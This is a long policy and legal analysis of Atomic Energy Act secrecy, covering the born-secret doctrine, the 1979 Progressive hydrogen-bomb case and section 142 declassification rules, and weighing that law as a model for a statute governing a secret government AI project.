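# Atomic Energy Act Secrecy as a Model for a Government AI Project

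## Secrecy by executive order and secrecy by statute

The United States keeps its secrets under two sets of rules. Most secrets, such as war plans and the names of spies, fall under an executive order, a directive that the President issues to the executive branch without a vote in Congress. Nuclear secrets fall under a statute, the Atomic Energy Act, which Congress passed in 1946 and rewrote in 1954. The Act made a whole subject secret by law and put a new civilian agency, the Atomic Energy Commission, in charge of it. Congress also created the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, made up of members from both houses, to oversee the agency, and gave it a legal right to know about the agency's work as it happened.

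Some current proposals would put a secret government AI project under the same kind of law, an AI secrecy statute. Their merit depends on whether such a law limits the President and the President's officials or mainly extends their power over private research. The nuclear record can help answer that question.

### How an executive order makes a secret

The Obama administration's *Executive Order 13526* (2009), which no later president appears to have replaced, sets the rules for the larger system. Information classified under such an order is called national security information. An official can classify information for the first time only if four conditions are met. The official must have "original classification authority", which starts with the President and Vice President and is delegated in writing to particular officials or posts. The government must own or control the information,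 or have produced or commissioned it. The information must fall into one of eight categories. And the official must have reasonable grounds to expect that a leak would damage national security, and must be able to identify or describe the damage.

The categories are broad, covering intelligence, cryptology, the vulnerabilities and capabilities of systems, and "scientific, technological, or economic matters relating to the national security". Basic research with no clear bearing on national security cannot be classified, but much of what a government AI project produced would fit the categories without any change to the order. The level depends on the harm expected from disclosure: Confidential for damage, Secret for serious damage, and Top Secret for exceptionally grave damage. People who copy or summarise classified information need no classification authority. They carry the marking forward,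 so one official's decision can spread to many documents. Classification also has an end date, by default ten years after the decision and ordinarily no more than 25.

To see information classified at any level, a reader needs both a clearance and a "need to know". The government grants a clearance when it finds, usually after a background investigation, that it can trust a person with secrets up to a given level. A reader has a need to know when whoever holds the information accepts that the reader's work requires it. The strict form of this rule came from scientists. *Classification Under the Atomic Energy Act*, a history of the nuclear rules, traces it to the civilian research body that President Franklin Roosevelt approved in 1940, whose leaders wanted to convince a sceptical military that professors could keep secrets. Each worker got only the information that his own tasks required.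 The body's secretary later thought that wartime research had probably carried this too far, losing time and manpower. The rule also has a political effect, since a person with the highest clearance can work inside a project for years without knowing its overall purpose.

Presidents can change the classification system by signing a new executive order. Roosevelt issued the first classification order in March 1940, relying on a 1938 statute about the security of military installations. The Congressional Research Service's *Security Classification Policy and Procedure* found no sign in the statute's history that Congress expected it to lead to a classification system. Presidents had issued nine such orders by 1995, according to *History of Classification and Declassification* (1996), by the Energy Department's Office of Nuclear and National Security Information.

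A classification rule can change back and forth from one executive order to the next. In 1978 Jimmy Carter required officials to find "identifiable damage" before they classified anything, and to favor openness when in doubt. Ronald Reagan dropped the requirement in 1982 and had officials favor secrecy when in doubt. Bill Clinton restored the identifiable damage requirement in 1995 and told officials not to classify information if there was significant doubt about the need. George W. Bush removed the rule on doubt in 2003, and Barack Obama restored it in 2009. Congress voted on none of these changes. It has passed limited legislation on classification, such as the Reducing Over-Classification Act of 2010, which the Congressional Research Service's *Classified Information Policy and Executive Order 13526* discusses alongside the Obama order, but the President still writes the basic rules.

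### The split of 1946

Nuclear secrecy began outside government. From 1939 the physicist Leo Szilard pressed colleagues in the United States, Britain and France to hold back their papers on uranium fission because he feared that Nazi Germany would build a bomb. When scientists discussed the matter with a government committee in April 1940, an admiral attending as an observer suggested that they impose whatever censorship they thought necessary; the government would do nothing. By June a committee under the physicist Gregory Breit had begun to review fission papers before publication.

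The scheme may have mattered a good deal. One withheld paper reported that graphite would work well in a reactor. *Classification Under the Atomic Energy Act* recounts that German scientists tested graphite themselves, got the wrong result and turned to heavy water, but never obtained enough of it.

The Manhattan Project, the Army's wartime bomb programme, then brought this research under military control and under Roosevelt's order. In 1946 Congress moved atomic energy from the Army to the Commission's five civilians and created Restricted Data, a class of nuclear information that is secret under the Act, whoever creates it, until the responsible officials remove it from the class. Harry Truman's 1951 order exempted Restricted Data from its rules, and secrecy by executive order and secrecy by statute have run side by side since. No American law other than the 1946 Act and its 1954 successor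 has made a whole field of knowledge secret by default. *Classification Under the Atomic Energy Act* calls them the only US statutes to set up a programme for restricting information, which is a little strong, because the Invention Secrecy Act of 1951 lets officials order a private inventor to keep a patent application secret.

According to the Energy Department's Office of Nuclear and National Security Information, Congress used a statute because it and the President felt that nuclear weapons information needed strict regulation and enforcement that only a law applying to all citizens could provide. On this account, the purpose was to increase control over everyone, not to restrain the President. The office wrote this fifty years later, about rules that the department had inherited and still ran, so it is better evidence of how officials understood the law than of what Congress wanted in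 1946.

The statute did, however, bind one powerful part of the executive branch for a while. Only people whom the Commission had cleared could receive Restricted Data, and its clearances were so slow that some servicemen finished their enlistments before theirs came through. The armed forces were eager to take charge of the growing stockpile but had to wait. The Defense Department lobbied for looser rules, and in 1954 Congress let military personnel with military clearances see some of the information. It also created a less tightly held class, Formerly Restricted Data, for facts about the military use of the weapons. Because the Commission was itself an executive agency, the episode is evidence that a statute can divide power within the executive, which is a weaker constraint than limiting the executive as a whole.

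Side by side, the two systems look like this:

| | National security information | Restricted Data |
|---|---|---|
| Source of authority | An executive order, which any president can replace | The Atomic Energy Act, which only Congress can amend |
| What triggers secrecy | An official's decision that disclosure would do describable damage | The subject matter; on the "born secret" reading, no decision is necessary |
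| Whom it binds | Officials, contractors and others who accept the government's terms of access | Everyone, on the government's reading, including researchers with no government tie |
| Who releases | The official who classified it, a successor or a superior | Originally the Commission, now the Energy Department; jointly with the Defense Department for facts about military use |
| Who in Congress learns of it | Nobody, by virtue of the order; separate statutes require reports on some activities, such as intelligence | From 1946 to 1977 the Joint Committee, by right |

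The row on whom the rules bind needs a qualification. Even under the executive-order system, criminal statutes, chiefly the Espionage Act of 1917, punish some disclosures of defence information by anyone, including private citizens. But under the Atomic Energy Act, as the government reads it, outsiders can face legal action for publishing their own ideas as well as for passing on the government's secrets.

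### Executive capture and the rival claim

If a government AI project ran under the executive-order system, the executive branch would both operate it and decide what about it was secret. Through clearances and need to know, executive officials would also choose who learned of it, including who in Congress did, within the limits of those separate reporting statutes. A president or a few officials could then use the project for their own ends, and hardly anyone would be in a position to notice. This danger, called executive capture here, does not require anyone to break the secrecy rules, because those misusing the project would also be applying the rules.

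The Obama order forbids classifying information to conceal a violation of law or to spare a person or an agency embarrassment, but its enforcement is weak. People who think information is improperly classified may challenge it only if they already hold it lawfully. The order promises that they won't face retribution and lets them appeal to an interagency panel, but that panel is part of the executive branch. The order also says not to classify information when there is significant doubt about the need to, but this creates no right that a court could enforce. A president could change any of these limits by signing a new order.

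The case for a statute is that it would break this circle in two ways. A president could not repeal it alone, and it would give a committee of Congress, whose members the President did not appoint and cannot dismiss, a right to information about the project. The value of that right depends on whether the members use it and whether officials tell them the truth.

The rival claim is that a statute on the nuclear model would mainly give officials a power over private researchers that they now lack, in return for oversight that may or may not work. The present executive order covers only information that the government owns, commissioned or controls. Under it, a contractor who produces something that seems to need classification must protect it and send it to the relevant agency, which has 30 days to decide. The order does not cover a training method that a company develops with its own money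 on its own computers, or a theorem that a professor proves without a federal grant, but the statute would.

Both claims could be true of the same law, and they concern parts of it that Congress could separate. Congress could require officials to keep a committee informed about a government AI project without making any private research secret, or it could do the reverse. The 1946 Act did both, so its record is useful for judging each, but the success of one part is not a reason to adopt the other.

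### Where the government stands on frontier AI

As of early December 2026, the federal government's involvement with frontier AI, the most capable models of the day, is close and mostly voluntary. In June President Trump signed an executive order that provides for a classified process to benchmark the cyber abilities of AI models (Lennett, *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*, 2026). The testing is therefore already secret, even though private firms own the models. The National Security Agency (NSA), which makes and breaks codes for the government, decides which models count as "covered frontier models". Companies give access voluntarily, and the order rules out any mandatory licence. Vetting can take up to a month before a model's public release, according to Magnolia Tribune's *Trump signs an executive order to vet top AI models* (2026).

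In October Trump put the Director of National Intelligence, Jay Clayton, in charge of a new White House task force, the "Super Intelligence Force" (Fortune, *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton*, 2026). On 15 October the Force adopted a charter that gave it 120 days to settle how the government should handle AI. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reports that the Force discussed no new laws or rules at that meeting, but that one of its leaders is to build a system for companies to report breaches and other incidents. On 3 December members of the Force met six companies that had signed a voluntary safety accord in September. The companies agreed to hire external auditors by the end of the year, according to a White House statement (CNA, *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*, 2026).

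None of this is a government project to build frontier AI. The Force will not be a research laboratory, according to Financial Express' *Who is Jay Clayton?*, and no secret national project appears to be publicly known. The lack of public reports is weak evidence for or against one. In 1940 and 1941, the shortage of American papers on the atomic nucleus led a Russian expert to conclude that the United States had made the subject secret.

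The closest parallel to nuclear secrecy in AI so far involves encryption. *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) reports that on 2 December the NSA and two other federal bodies announced that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some encryption now in use. The agencies said the discoveries did not pose an immediate and widespread threat. An official would not name the companies, according to *NSA Urges Immediate Cryptographic Upgrade, Citing AI and Quantum Advances* (Hindustan Times), and the details remain undisclosed.

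A day later the New York Times, relying on unnamed sources, reported that the NSA had earlier asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their cryptography research and to confine any further work to a small team in close contact with the agency. *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports* (Faisal, 2026) and *NSA bat OpenAI und Anthropic um Forschungspause* (Cornelißen, 2026) summarised the story when neither the agency nor the companies had confirmed or denied it. The classification order does not cover mathematics that a company has worked out for itself unless the government comes to control it. If the report is right, the NSA was therefore relying on the goodwill of the people doing the research, roughly as Szilard did in 1939. Under a statute that treated such work as the Atomic Energy Act treats bomb design, the agency could have told the companies that their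 results were already secret.

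## The Progressive case and free speech

In 1979 the Energy Department told *The Progressive*, a small political magazine, that an article it was about to print was already secret, although nobody claimed that the author had seen a classified document. The magazine refused to change the article, and the government sued. *United States v. The Progressive* became the main court test of whether the Atomic Energy Act can stop private citizens from publishing their own work.

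### Howard Morland's article

The Progressive was a left-leaning monthly in Madison, Wisconsin, with a circulation of about 40,000. In 1978 its editors asked Howard Morland, a freelance writer, for an article on government secrecy. Morland was a former Air Force officer and commercial pilot who had taken only a few science courses at university. He spent six months reading, interviewing department officials and visiting weapons plants and museums, according to DeVolpi, Marsh and colleagues (1981) in *Born Secret*. They were scientists at Argonne, a government laboratory that does not design weapons. They reviewed Morland's draft before the dispute began and later testified for the defence and gave it technical help, so they are well informed but not neutral.

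Morland found some of his best clues in encyclopedias. He had read in a book by Herbert York, the first director of the Livermore weapons laboratory, that the central idea of the hydrogen bomb was still secret. He then compared encyclopedia articles, including one by Edward Teller and one by Hans Bethe, who had both worked on the original design. Morland (1999) recounts in *The Holocaust Bomb* that the drawings beside both articles showed a feature the government later called one of three essential parts of the secret. The captions were misleading, and he needed a few months to work out the rest. He wanted to show that secrets of this kind protected nobody and kept the public out of decisions about nuclear weapons.

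The Argonne scientists thought the draft was plausible but wrong in places. It gave none of the sizes or proportions a designer would need. They judged that only a large, technically advanced nation could use it, and only by spending billions of dollars. Most saw no harm in publication, but one, George Stanford, worried that it would take away some of the bomb's mystique and prompt research that nobody would otherwise have started. George Rathjens, a political scientist at MIT who had obtained a draft from a student, made a similar argument to the editors. When they rejected his argument, he gave the draft to the Energy Department.

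The editors also sent the department a copy themselves on 27 February 1979 and asked it to check the technical details. Officials answered that the article contained Restricted Data. On 2 March an assistant secretary offered to help rewrite the secret parts so that the rest could appear. The magazine declined, and the government sued on 8 March. Judge Robert Warren (1979) set out this sequence in *United States v. Progressive, Inc*. On 9 March he issued a temporary restraining order, a short emergency ban. According to Morland, Warren had not yet read the article and said he wanted to think carefully before handing a hydrogen bomb to Idi Amin, the dictator of Uganda.

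### "Classified at birth"

The government relied on two sections of the Act. One makes it a crime to communicate, transmit or disclose Restricted Data "with reason to believe" that someone will use it to injure the United States or to help a foreign nation. The other lets the Attorney General ask a court for an injunction against anyone about to violate the Act. To win, the government had to show that the article contained Restricted Data, that printing it in a magazine counted as communicating it, and that the defendants had reason to believe someone would use it in one of those ways.

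The government also relied on the "born secret" reading of the Act, under which information about nuclear weapons is secret from the moment it exists, with no official decision needed. On that reading, it argued, it made no difference if Morland had worked out the material himself. One of its briefs, which Goodale (1979) quotes in *'Born Classified'*, said that Congress had deliberately made such information "classified at birth" because sensitive information could otherwise get out before officials could assess and classify it.

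The defendants replied that any diligent reader could find everything in the article. The government accepted that some of it was public, but said the danger came from explaining together several concepts that nobody had published together before. On this view, a fact may still be secret after an earlier disclosure, and a court has to ask what the new publication would add in practice.

James Goodale, a lawyer and an executive of the New York Times Company, pointed out that every invention is a combination of facts in the public domain. If combining them makes a secret, any new idea about atomic weapons belongs to the government as soon as someone has it. This is a good objection, but part of the government's argument was also good. Warren gave the example of G. I. Taylor, who calculated the yield of the first nuclear explosion from a photograph in Life magazine. Very few of the millions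 of people who could see the photograph could have done that calculation. Bethe, whose encyclopedia article had been one of Morland's sources, swore in an affidavit that the design concepts in Morland's article did not appear in the public literature. Morland thought that this affidavit persuaded Warren more than any other.

### Warren's injunction

On 26 March Warren offered the two sides a panel of two weapons scientists, two media representatives and a lawyer or retired judge, which would try to settle what to cut. The idea came from the Federation of American Scientists, which feared that the case would damage both press freedom and efforts to stop the spread of nuclear weapons. The offer failed, and Warren granted a preliminary injunction, a ban that lasts until a full trial. He also ordered the magazine to account for every copy and to keep its notes and tapes somewhere safe, according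 to a news report of the time, *Judge, in landmark decision, bars article on H-bomb*.

Warren found that the article contained concepts vital to the hydrogen bomb that he could not find in public sources. He thought it could help a medium-sized nation avoid dead ends and develop the bomb sooner, though he did not consider it a do-it-yourself guide, because building the bomb takes a large industrial base and many skilled people. He saw no plausible reason why the public needed technical details to debate nuclear policy.

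Warren dealt with intent briefly. Erwin Knoll, the editor, had told the court he was "totally convinced" that publication would benefit the United States. Warren nonetheless found that the defendants had reason to believe it would injure the country or help a foreign one. The only support he offered in that passage was that not all the data was public, which is weak evidence of what the editors believed. Zhang and Henderson, in *AI "Born Secret"?*, read him as assuming intent once the government had shown that the information could do harm.

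The finding has a better defence than the one Warren gave. "Reason to believe" can mean what a reasonable person would have concluded, and senior officials had told the editors that publication would help other countries. But if an official warning is enough, the department can satisfy the intent requirement for any publisher by issuing one. That requirement was the main limit on a very broad ban, and on either reading it was a weak limit.

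### The Pentagon Papers and the missing statute

A prior restraint is a government ban on speech before publication, and American courts presume that such bans are unconstitutional. When the Progressive case arose in 1979, the leading precedent was from 1971, when the Nixon administration tried to stop the New York Times and the Washington Post from printing the Pentagon Papers, a classified history of American decisions on Vietnam. The Supreme Court ruled for the newspapers by six votes to three. In its joint opinion, the Court said only that the government had not met its heavy burden of justifying the ban, and the justices gave their reasons in separate opinions.

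The administration had no statute that clearly authorised an injunction. It first relied on a section of the Espionage Act that punishes anyone who wilfully "communicates" defence information. The trial judge in New York held that Congress had deliberately left publishing out of that section. The administration then relied on the President's inherent power to protect national security.

Some of the justices who voted for the newspapers emphasized the lack of a statute. *The Government's Classification of Private Ideas* (House Committee on Government Operations, 1980) sets out their opinions. Justice White was sure that publication would do substantial damage, but he still voted against the government, "at least in the absence of express and appropriately limited congressional authorization". Justice Marshall focused almost entirely on the lack of a statute, and noted that Congress had twice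 refused to give the executive by law the power it was now claiming. If both had voted the other way, the newspapers would have lost five to four. Nobody can know whether a statute would have changed their votes, and White would not have accepted just any statute.

In 1979 the government's lawyers told Warren that this time the executive was not relying on inherent power alone. Congress had itself decided that Restricted Data should not get out, and had given the courts a way to stop it. Warren agreed, and called the existence of a specific statute the "most vital difference" between the two cases. (He also thought the Vietnam history was old, and more likely to embarrass the government than to endanger anyone.)

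The magazine answered that the Act was neither express nor limited, since the section on disclosure never mentions publishing. Goodale thought its drafters had probably copied the Espionage Act, so "communicate" should mean the same in both. The legal scholars Edgar and Schmidt had searched the Act's long legislative history in 1973 and found nothing on the question. Warren decided the question in one sentence, saying he was convinced the words covered a magazine.

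A secrecy statute can therefore strengthen the executive against publishers. The Atomic Energy Act may have limited presidents elsewhere, but in this case it gave officials the backing of Congress, which their predecessors had lacked in 1971. The statute may have mattered less than Warren implied with the words "most vital," because he also concluded that the danger would have justified an injunction without any statute. An appeals court might have rejected that second conclusion, leaving the government dependent on the Act.

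### Did the injunction meet the test?

The usual test for a prior restraint on national security grounds, from Justice Stewart's opinion in the Pentagon Papers case, is that disclosure must "surely result in direct, immediate, and irreparable damage" to the nation or its people. Justice Brennan was stricter. He accepted that a court might suppress information that would set off a nuclear holocaust, but only if the government proved that publication would inevitably, directly and immediately cause it. He said it was not enough to claim that publication "could", "might" or "may" do harm. The precedent behind both opinions is *Near v. Minnesota* (1931), in which the Court struck down a ban on a newspaper but said that a government at war could stop the publication of its troop movements.

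Warren held that the article met Stewart's test and compared publishing it to publishing troop movements. His findings partly support this. The damage would have been irreparable, since nobody can recall a secret once it is in print. It is harder to call the damage direct or immediate, because a foreign government would have had to read the article, decide to build a hydrogen bomb and then put years of industrial work into it. The damage was also not certain. One of Warren's findings says that publication "will" cause direct and immediate damage by speeding up other countries' weapons programmes, but elsewhere he wrote that the article "could" speed them up, and his reasons support only the weaker claim.

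Warren based his decision on what he called the "disparity of risk". Wrongly ruling against the magazine would infringe press freedom, which a later court could correct, but wrongly ruling against the government might help to bring about a nuclear war. This is a sensible way to think about catastrophes, and the Supreme Court had said something similar in 1978. In a case about punishing a newspaper after publication, it told judges to weigh how bad and how likely a danger is against the need for free expression. But Stewart's test for bans before publication requires near certainty, however large the possible harm. Under that test, Warren probably should have denied the injunction.

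Later events give weak support to the same view. Morland pointed out more than two decades later that the five countries with acknowledged hydrogen bombs were the same five as in 1979. That count leaves out India and North Korea, which have said they tested such weapons in 1998 and 2017 respectively. The physicist Freeman Dyson, who had told Morland that millions would suffer because of the article, wrote in 1984 that ending the mystery had probably helped slow the arms race. None of this proves the article was harmless, because nobody knows what other governments would have done without it.

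### How the secret got out

The magazine appealed and asked for a quick hearing. In July the Supreme Court refused to order one because the magazine had been slow with its own filings. Meanwhile, an investigator for the American Civil Liberties Union found technical reports on hydrogen bombs in a library at Los Alamos that was open to the public, and the government reclassified the reports and closed the library. When the magazine asked Warren to lift the injunction, he answered with a classified opinion. According to EBSCO's account of the case, the defendants never got permission to read it.

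Other people were repeating Morland's work. A reporter for the Milwaukee Sentinel spent a week in public libraries and then published his own article on thermonuclear weapons. The Progressive offered the article to the appeals court as evidence. Knoll explained in a recording held by MPR (1979), the Minnesota public radio network, that the court's order barred him from even saying whether the article was accurate.

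The case collapsed because of Charles Hansen, a computer programmer in California who studied nuclear weapons as a hobby. He believed the department had let its own leading scientists publish the basic ideas for years and was now holding private citizens to a different standard. In late August he wrote an 18-page letter containing much the same information as Morland's article and sent it to three members of Congress and several newspapers. The department classified the letter. On 15 September the government obtained an order against a student newspaper in Berkeley that was about to print it. The next day the Madison Press Connection printed the letter in full. Officials had not known that the paper had a copy.

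The government dropped the case on 17 September, four days after the appeals court heard argument. The court never ruled on the substance, and the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Seventh Circuit's *United States v. Progressive, Inc* (1979) records only a dismissal on 1 October. Morland's article appeared unchanged in the November issue, six months late. In a settlement a year later, the government promised not to prosecute anyone. Warren refused to withdraw his orders, and the magazine had to pay its own legal costs of about $250,000.

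As a result, no higher court has reviewed the born secret reading as the government applied it to Morland. Warren did not discuss that reading by name, though he could hardly have granted the injunction without accepting some version of it. His decision does not bind other courts.

The lawsuit also did some of the damage it was meant to prevent. Government weapons experts are normally forbidden to confirm or deny published accounts of bomb design. But to get the injunction, the Secretary of Defense swore publicly that the article was generally correct, and a department consultant swore that it went far beyond anything in print. The Argonne scientists had been unable to tell from the draft how close Morland was to a real weapon, but after the affidavits, any foreign government knew that he was generally right.

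### For and against the rule

The best argument for making information secret at birth is that disclosure cannot be undone. If secrecy begins only when an official acts, anyone with a dangerous idea is free to publish it before officials know it exists. The department told Congress in June 1980 that secrecy at birth was as vital as it had been after the Second World War, because more countries and terrorist groups were trying to get nuclear weapons. Some of the magazine's allies accepted part of this argument. DeVolpi and colleagues wrote that secrecy can usefully slow the spread of nuclear weapons, but argued that too much of it harms national security.

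The magazine's lawyers argued that the Act was overbroad, meaning that it banned constitutionally protected speech along with speech the government may stop. It covered all data on the subject, regardless of where the data came from or how widely available it was, unless officials had released it. The lawyers also argued that the Act was too vague to give fair notice, because an ordinary citizen could not find out what officials had declassified. Warren found the Act neither vague nor overbroad "as applied to this case".

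Critics also objected to making public information secret. In 1945 an appeals court had ruled that a report for Germany on the American aircraft industry was not espionage, because its author had compiled it from magazines, catalogues and other lawful sources. The government had its own precedents, including a 1975 appeals court ruling that a leak does not by itself put classified information in the public domain. But the press lawyer Floyd Abrams told a House subcommittee that such a law "cannot work", because nobody can make something secret again once people know it.

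The facts of the case support the critics on one point. The department had Morland's article for ten days before the court stopped it, ample time for an official to read it and decide whether to classify it. A rule that let officials classify private work after seeing it, and then seek a court order, would have stopped Morland just as well. Secrecy at birth adds something when officials do not know about a publication in advance, as with the Press Connection. But nobody can seek an injunction in that situation, so the rule can work only through the threat of prosecution.

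### The House report of 1980

The House Committee on Government Operations spent nine months studying government control of private ideas and reported in December 1980. It made findings and recommendations on secret patents and cryptography, but none on Restricted Data. The settlement had released about 95 percent of the court papers, but they had not reached the committee in time. The committee said it could not judge the case without them and promised a second report.

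It published a long factual account and a history of the born secret idea by the department's chief historian, Richard Hewlett. The account was hardly neutral. It said that the inquiry cast doubt on the "fitness and fairness" of classification practices, and that without prosecutions the department might be left with a virtually unenforceable Act. It also recorded two gaps in the law that department witnesses had acknowledged: private citizens commit no offence by merely possessing Restricted Data, and nobody can make them submit their work for review before they publish it.

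At the hearings, Representative Paul McCloskey, a California Republican, asked the department's deputy general counsel whether it relied mainly on the threat of the law rather than the law itself. "That may very well be true", the lawyer replied, though he denied that this was deliberate policy. McCloskey, a former prosecutor, doubted that a jury would convict a private citizen under the Act. He listed nine people, six of them government employees, who had written in good faith about what they believed was published information. The department then classified what they wrote. One of these documents was a letter from the four Argonne scientists asking a senator to investigate the department's disclosures in the Progressive case. The department kept the letter classified until the day before the subcommittee's hearing on the case, although it had already been published.

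The bill McCloskey attached to the report would have excluded lawfully published information, and anything derived from it, from Restricted Data. It would also have let the government punish private citizens only if they specifically intended to injure the United States or help a foreign nation. If Morland's sources were lawful, as he said, both provisions would have protected him. The department told the committee that the Act had worked well in court and that a major overhaul could be counterproductive. The "reason to believe" wording that McCloskey wanted to remove is still in the Act.

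## Who can release Restricted Data, and whether the President can override the statute

The Progressive's lawyers objected that the Atomic Energy Act covered every fact about nuclear weapons that officials had not released. How much the Act keeps secret therefore depends on who can release information and on what grounds. Section 142 sets the rules for removing information from Restricted Data, the category for information about the design, manufacture and use of nuclear weapons, the production of materials such as plutonium, and the use of those materials to produce energy.

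Section 142 is also a good test of whether a secrecy statute limits a president. Presidents can probably release any information classified under executive order, because every official's power to classify it comes from the president. If section 142 takes that freedom away for nuclear secrets, an AI secrecy statute could do the same for AI secrets.

### The procedure

The version of section 142 in the U.S. Code's *The Public Health and Welfare* still names the Atomic Energy Commission, although the Energy Department has inherited the Commission's role. Information can move in five ways:

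| Move | Who decides | Test | President's role |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restricted Data to the public | Energy Department | Publication poses no "undue risk" to the common defense and security | None |
| Restricted Data mainly about the military use of weapons, to the public | Energy and Defense Departments together | Publication poses no "unreasonable risk" | Decides if the departments disagree |
| Restricted Data to Formerly Restricted Data | Energy and Defense Departments together | The information mainly concerns the military use of weapons, and ordinary defense safeguards are adequate | None |
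| Restricted Data to Transclassified Foreign Nuclear Information | Energy Department and Director of National Intelligence together | The information concerns another country's nuclear programme, intelligence work requires the move, and ordinary safeguards are adequate | None |
| Weapon design or foreign nuclear information back to Restricted Data | The same pair that approved its removal | The reason for removal has gone or weakened, Restricted Data is the better protection, and the move serves national security | None |

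The test for release was once stricter. Under the 1946 Act, the Commission could release only what it could publish "without adversely affecting the common defense and security", and the five commissioners had to approve. *Declassifying Classified Information*, a handbook chapter hosted by the Federation of American Scientists, calls it unsurprising that the Commission released little. Congress changed the test to "undue risk" in 1954, partly to let industry use some of the information and partly to let the government share some with other countries. The newer wording lets officials accept a small risk for a large enough benefit.

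Section 142 also requires the department to review Restricted Data continuously, determine "from time to time" what it can safely publish, and then release it. But the section sets no deadlines, and the duty to release begins only when the department finds the risk acceptable, so officials can keep information secret by not deciding whether it is safe to publish.

The working rules are in part 1045 of title 10 of the Code of Federal Regulations. The Department of Energy's *Nuclear Classification and Declassification* (2018), which introduced the current version, bases them on the department's government-wide authority over Restricted Data, so other agencies must follow them too. Two officials make most of the decisions. The director of the Office of Classification decides whether new information is Restricted Data, and the director of the Office of Environment, Health, Safety and Security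 decides what to release.

Both directors weigh the seven questions in *Determining if Information is RD, FRD, or TFNI*, a section of the eCFR, the government's online edition of its regulations. (The abbreviations stand for Restricted Data, Formerly Restricted Data and Transclassified Foreign Nuclear Information.) The first is whether knowledgeable people already know the information so well that keeping it secret would discredit the classification system. The next four are whether publication would help someone defeat an American weapon, help another country build a weapon, help a terrorist build one, or damage foreign relations. The last two are whether it would benefit the public, for example through better-informed debate or economic growth, and whether it would benefit the government's own programmes.

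Anyone, with or without a security clearance, may propose that the department release information. The department must also review its classification guides, which list in detail what is secret, at least every five years, according to the eCFR's *Management of Restricted Data*. A leak does not count as an official release, but a sufficiently credible one can lead the department to consider releasing the information.

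Part 1045 softens the born secret rule. Under the definitions in the eCFR's *Nuclear Classification and Declassification* (2018), new information on the subject is presumed secret only until the director of classification rules on it, and the director may not classify it if there is significant doubt about the need. If a private person produced the information without a government contract, only the Secretary of Energy or the Deputy Secretary can declare it Restricted Data, and they must do so in writing. The department must then publish a notice, which need not reveal any details. Officials may not classify information as Restricted Data to conceal crimes, inefficiency or embarrassment. These protections are not in section 142, and the department, which wrote them, could rewrite them.

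### Secrets that do not expire

Under the Obama order, an ordinary secret usually lapses within 25 years. But documents that contain Restricted Data or Formerly Restricted Data "are never automatically declassified", according to the eCFR's *Classifying and Declassifying Matter Containing RD, FRD, or TFNI*. Such a report from 1950 stays secret until someone with the right authority reviews it and decides to release it.

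This also slows the release of secrets that have nothing to do with nuclear weapons. In 1995 Clinton ordered agencies to open old records automatically once they reached a certain age, which could have released nuclear information too. In 1996 Congress barred the Energy Secretary from carrying out automatic declassification where it might release documents containing Restricted Data. A later provision, set out in the U.S. Code's *Classified Information*, required agencies from October 1998 to search records page by page for nuclear information before declassifying them, unless they had found the records highly unlikely to contain any. The Secretary also had to report any accidental releases to the armed services committees every quarter.

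Congress restated the 1996 rule in December 2025, according to the notes in the U.S. Code's *Classification and declassification of Restricted Data*, so it is still law. These provisions limited President Clinton's power to open records, since his officials could not carry out his order as he had written it. They also made the government as a whole more secretive.

### Formerly Restricted Data and the way back

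Despite its name, Formerly Restricted Data is still secret, but the armed forces can handle it under looser rules. It includes the size of the arsenal and the location, storage, safety and explosive power of warheads, according to a news report on the website of the National Security Archive, a research institute at George Washington University. The foreign-nuclear category similarly lets intelligence agencies handle information under looser rules. It excludes British and Canadian programmes, and foreign information leaves the category when the department declassifies the comparable American information.

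Until 2013 these transfers went only one way. On 4 August 2011 the Energy Secretary, Steven Chu, asked Congress for the power to reverse them, writing that Formerly Restricted Data contained sensitive weapon design information that needed the stricter protection given to Restricted Data. The department would not elaborate when asked, but FAS's *Dept of Energy Wants to Reclassify Some Info as "Restricted Data"* cites a 2010 statement by an official of the department's classification office as a partial explanation. The official had said that Formerly Restricted Data included some of the most sensitive design information, on the arming, fuzing and hardening of warheads and on how the government prevents their unauthorised use.

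Congress granted the request in a defence act of January 2013, seventeen months after Chu's letter. If the rule had been in an executive order, the President could have made the same change by signing a document. The delay is therefore fairly good evidence that the statute limited what officials could do, although little was at stake for the public. Aftergood (2012), in *Congress Will Allow Energy Dept to Reclassify Nuke Info*, expected a negligible effect on the public because it could see neither class of information. Congress attached three conditions, but the departments that want to reclassify the information also judge whether those conditions have been met.

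Aftergood, who tracked government secrecy for the Federation of American Scientists, hoped the new power would help abolish Formerly Restricted Data. Officials could return the most sensitive facts to Restricted Data, publish the least sensitive (such as the sites of weapons depots that no longer exist), and move everything else into the ordinary classification system. Agencies would then have one less category to search for in historical records. However, both departments would have to agree to each removal, and he thought getting them to agree would probably take leadership from the White House.

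The Public Interest Declassification Board, a government advisory body, proposed a narrower change, in which agencies would review Formerly Restricted Data records more than 25 years old like any other classified records. This required a change in the law, which the Energy Department had not requested from Congress as of January 2012. In August 2026, Part 1045 still exempted all Formerly Restricted Data from automatic declassification, so the government has not adopted the proposal. Although the executive got a quick answer when it asked for more secrecy, nobody with the power to start the process seems to have pressed for a reduction.

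### Can a president release it alone?

The question became practical in August 2022, when the FBI searched Donald Trump's Florida home for classified papers, some reportedly about nuclear weapons. Trump's side claimed that he had declassified everything he took home while still president. Wellerstein (2022), in *Can Trump Just Declare Nuclear Secrets Unclassified?*, found this plausible in principle for ordinary secrets. He pointed to a 1994 order by Clinton that declassified about 45 million pages in the National Archives, apparently without anyone arguing that he lacked the power.

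Wellerstein, a historian of nuclear secrecy, thought it unlikely that presidents could declassify Restricted Data on their own authority. Under Section 142, the Energy Department starts the process, and the President's only explicit role is to settle disagreements between it and the Defense Department. The Act does give presidents other powers over Restricted Data, such as authorising its release to allies. Since Congress considered which powers presidents should have and did not include general declassification, it probably meant to withhold that power.

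The rules on allies strengthen this argument. The President may let the Defense Department share even weapon design information with an ally, but only under a formal agreement and after finding that sharing it will promote the common defense without unreasonable risk. Those conditions would make little sense if the President could publish the same information at any time.

A 1992 amendment is also good evidence that the President cannot override the statute. Congress added a clause under which the President "may publicly release Restricted Data regarding the nuclear weapons stockpile", but only if the United States and the former Soviet states reached a reciprocal agreement to release such data. The clause began with "Notwithstanding any other law", so the drafters evidently thought that some other law might stand in the way. They may only have wanted to remove a doubt, and Congress repealed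 the clause in 1994, so it does not settle the question. But it is hard to explain if everyone assumed that presidents already had the power to release the data.

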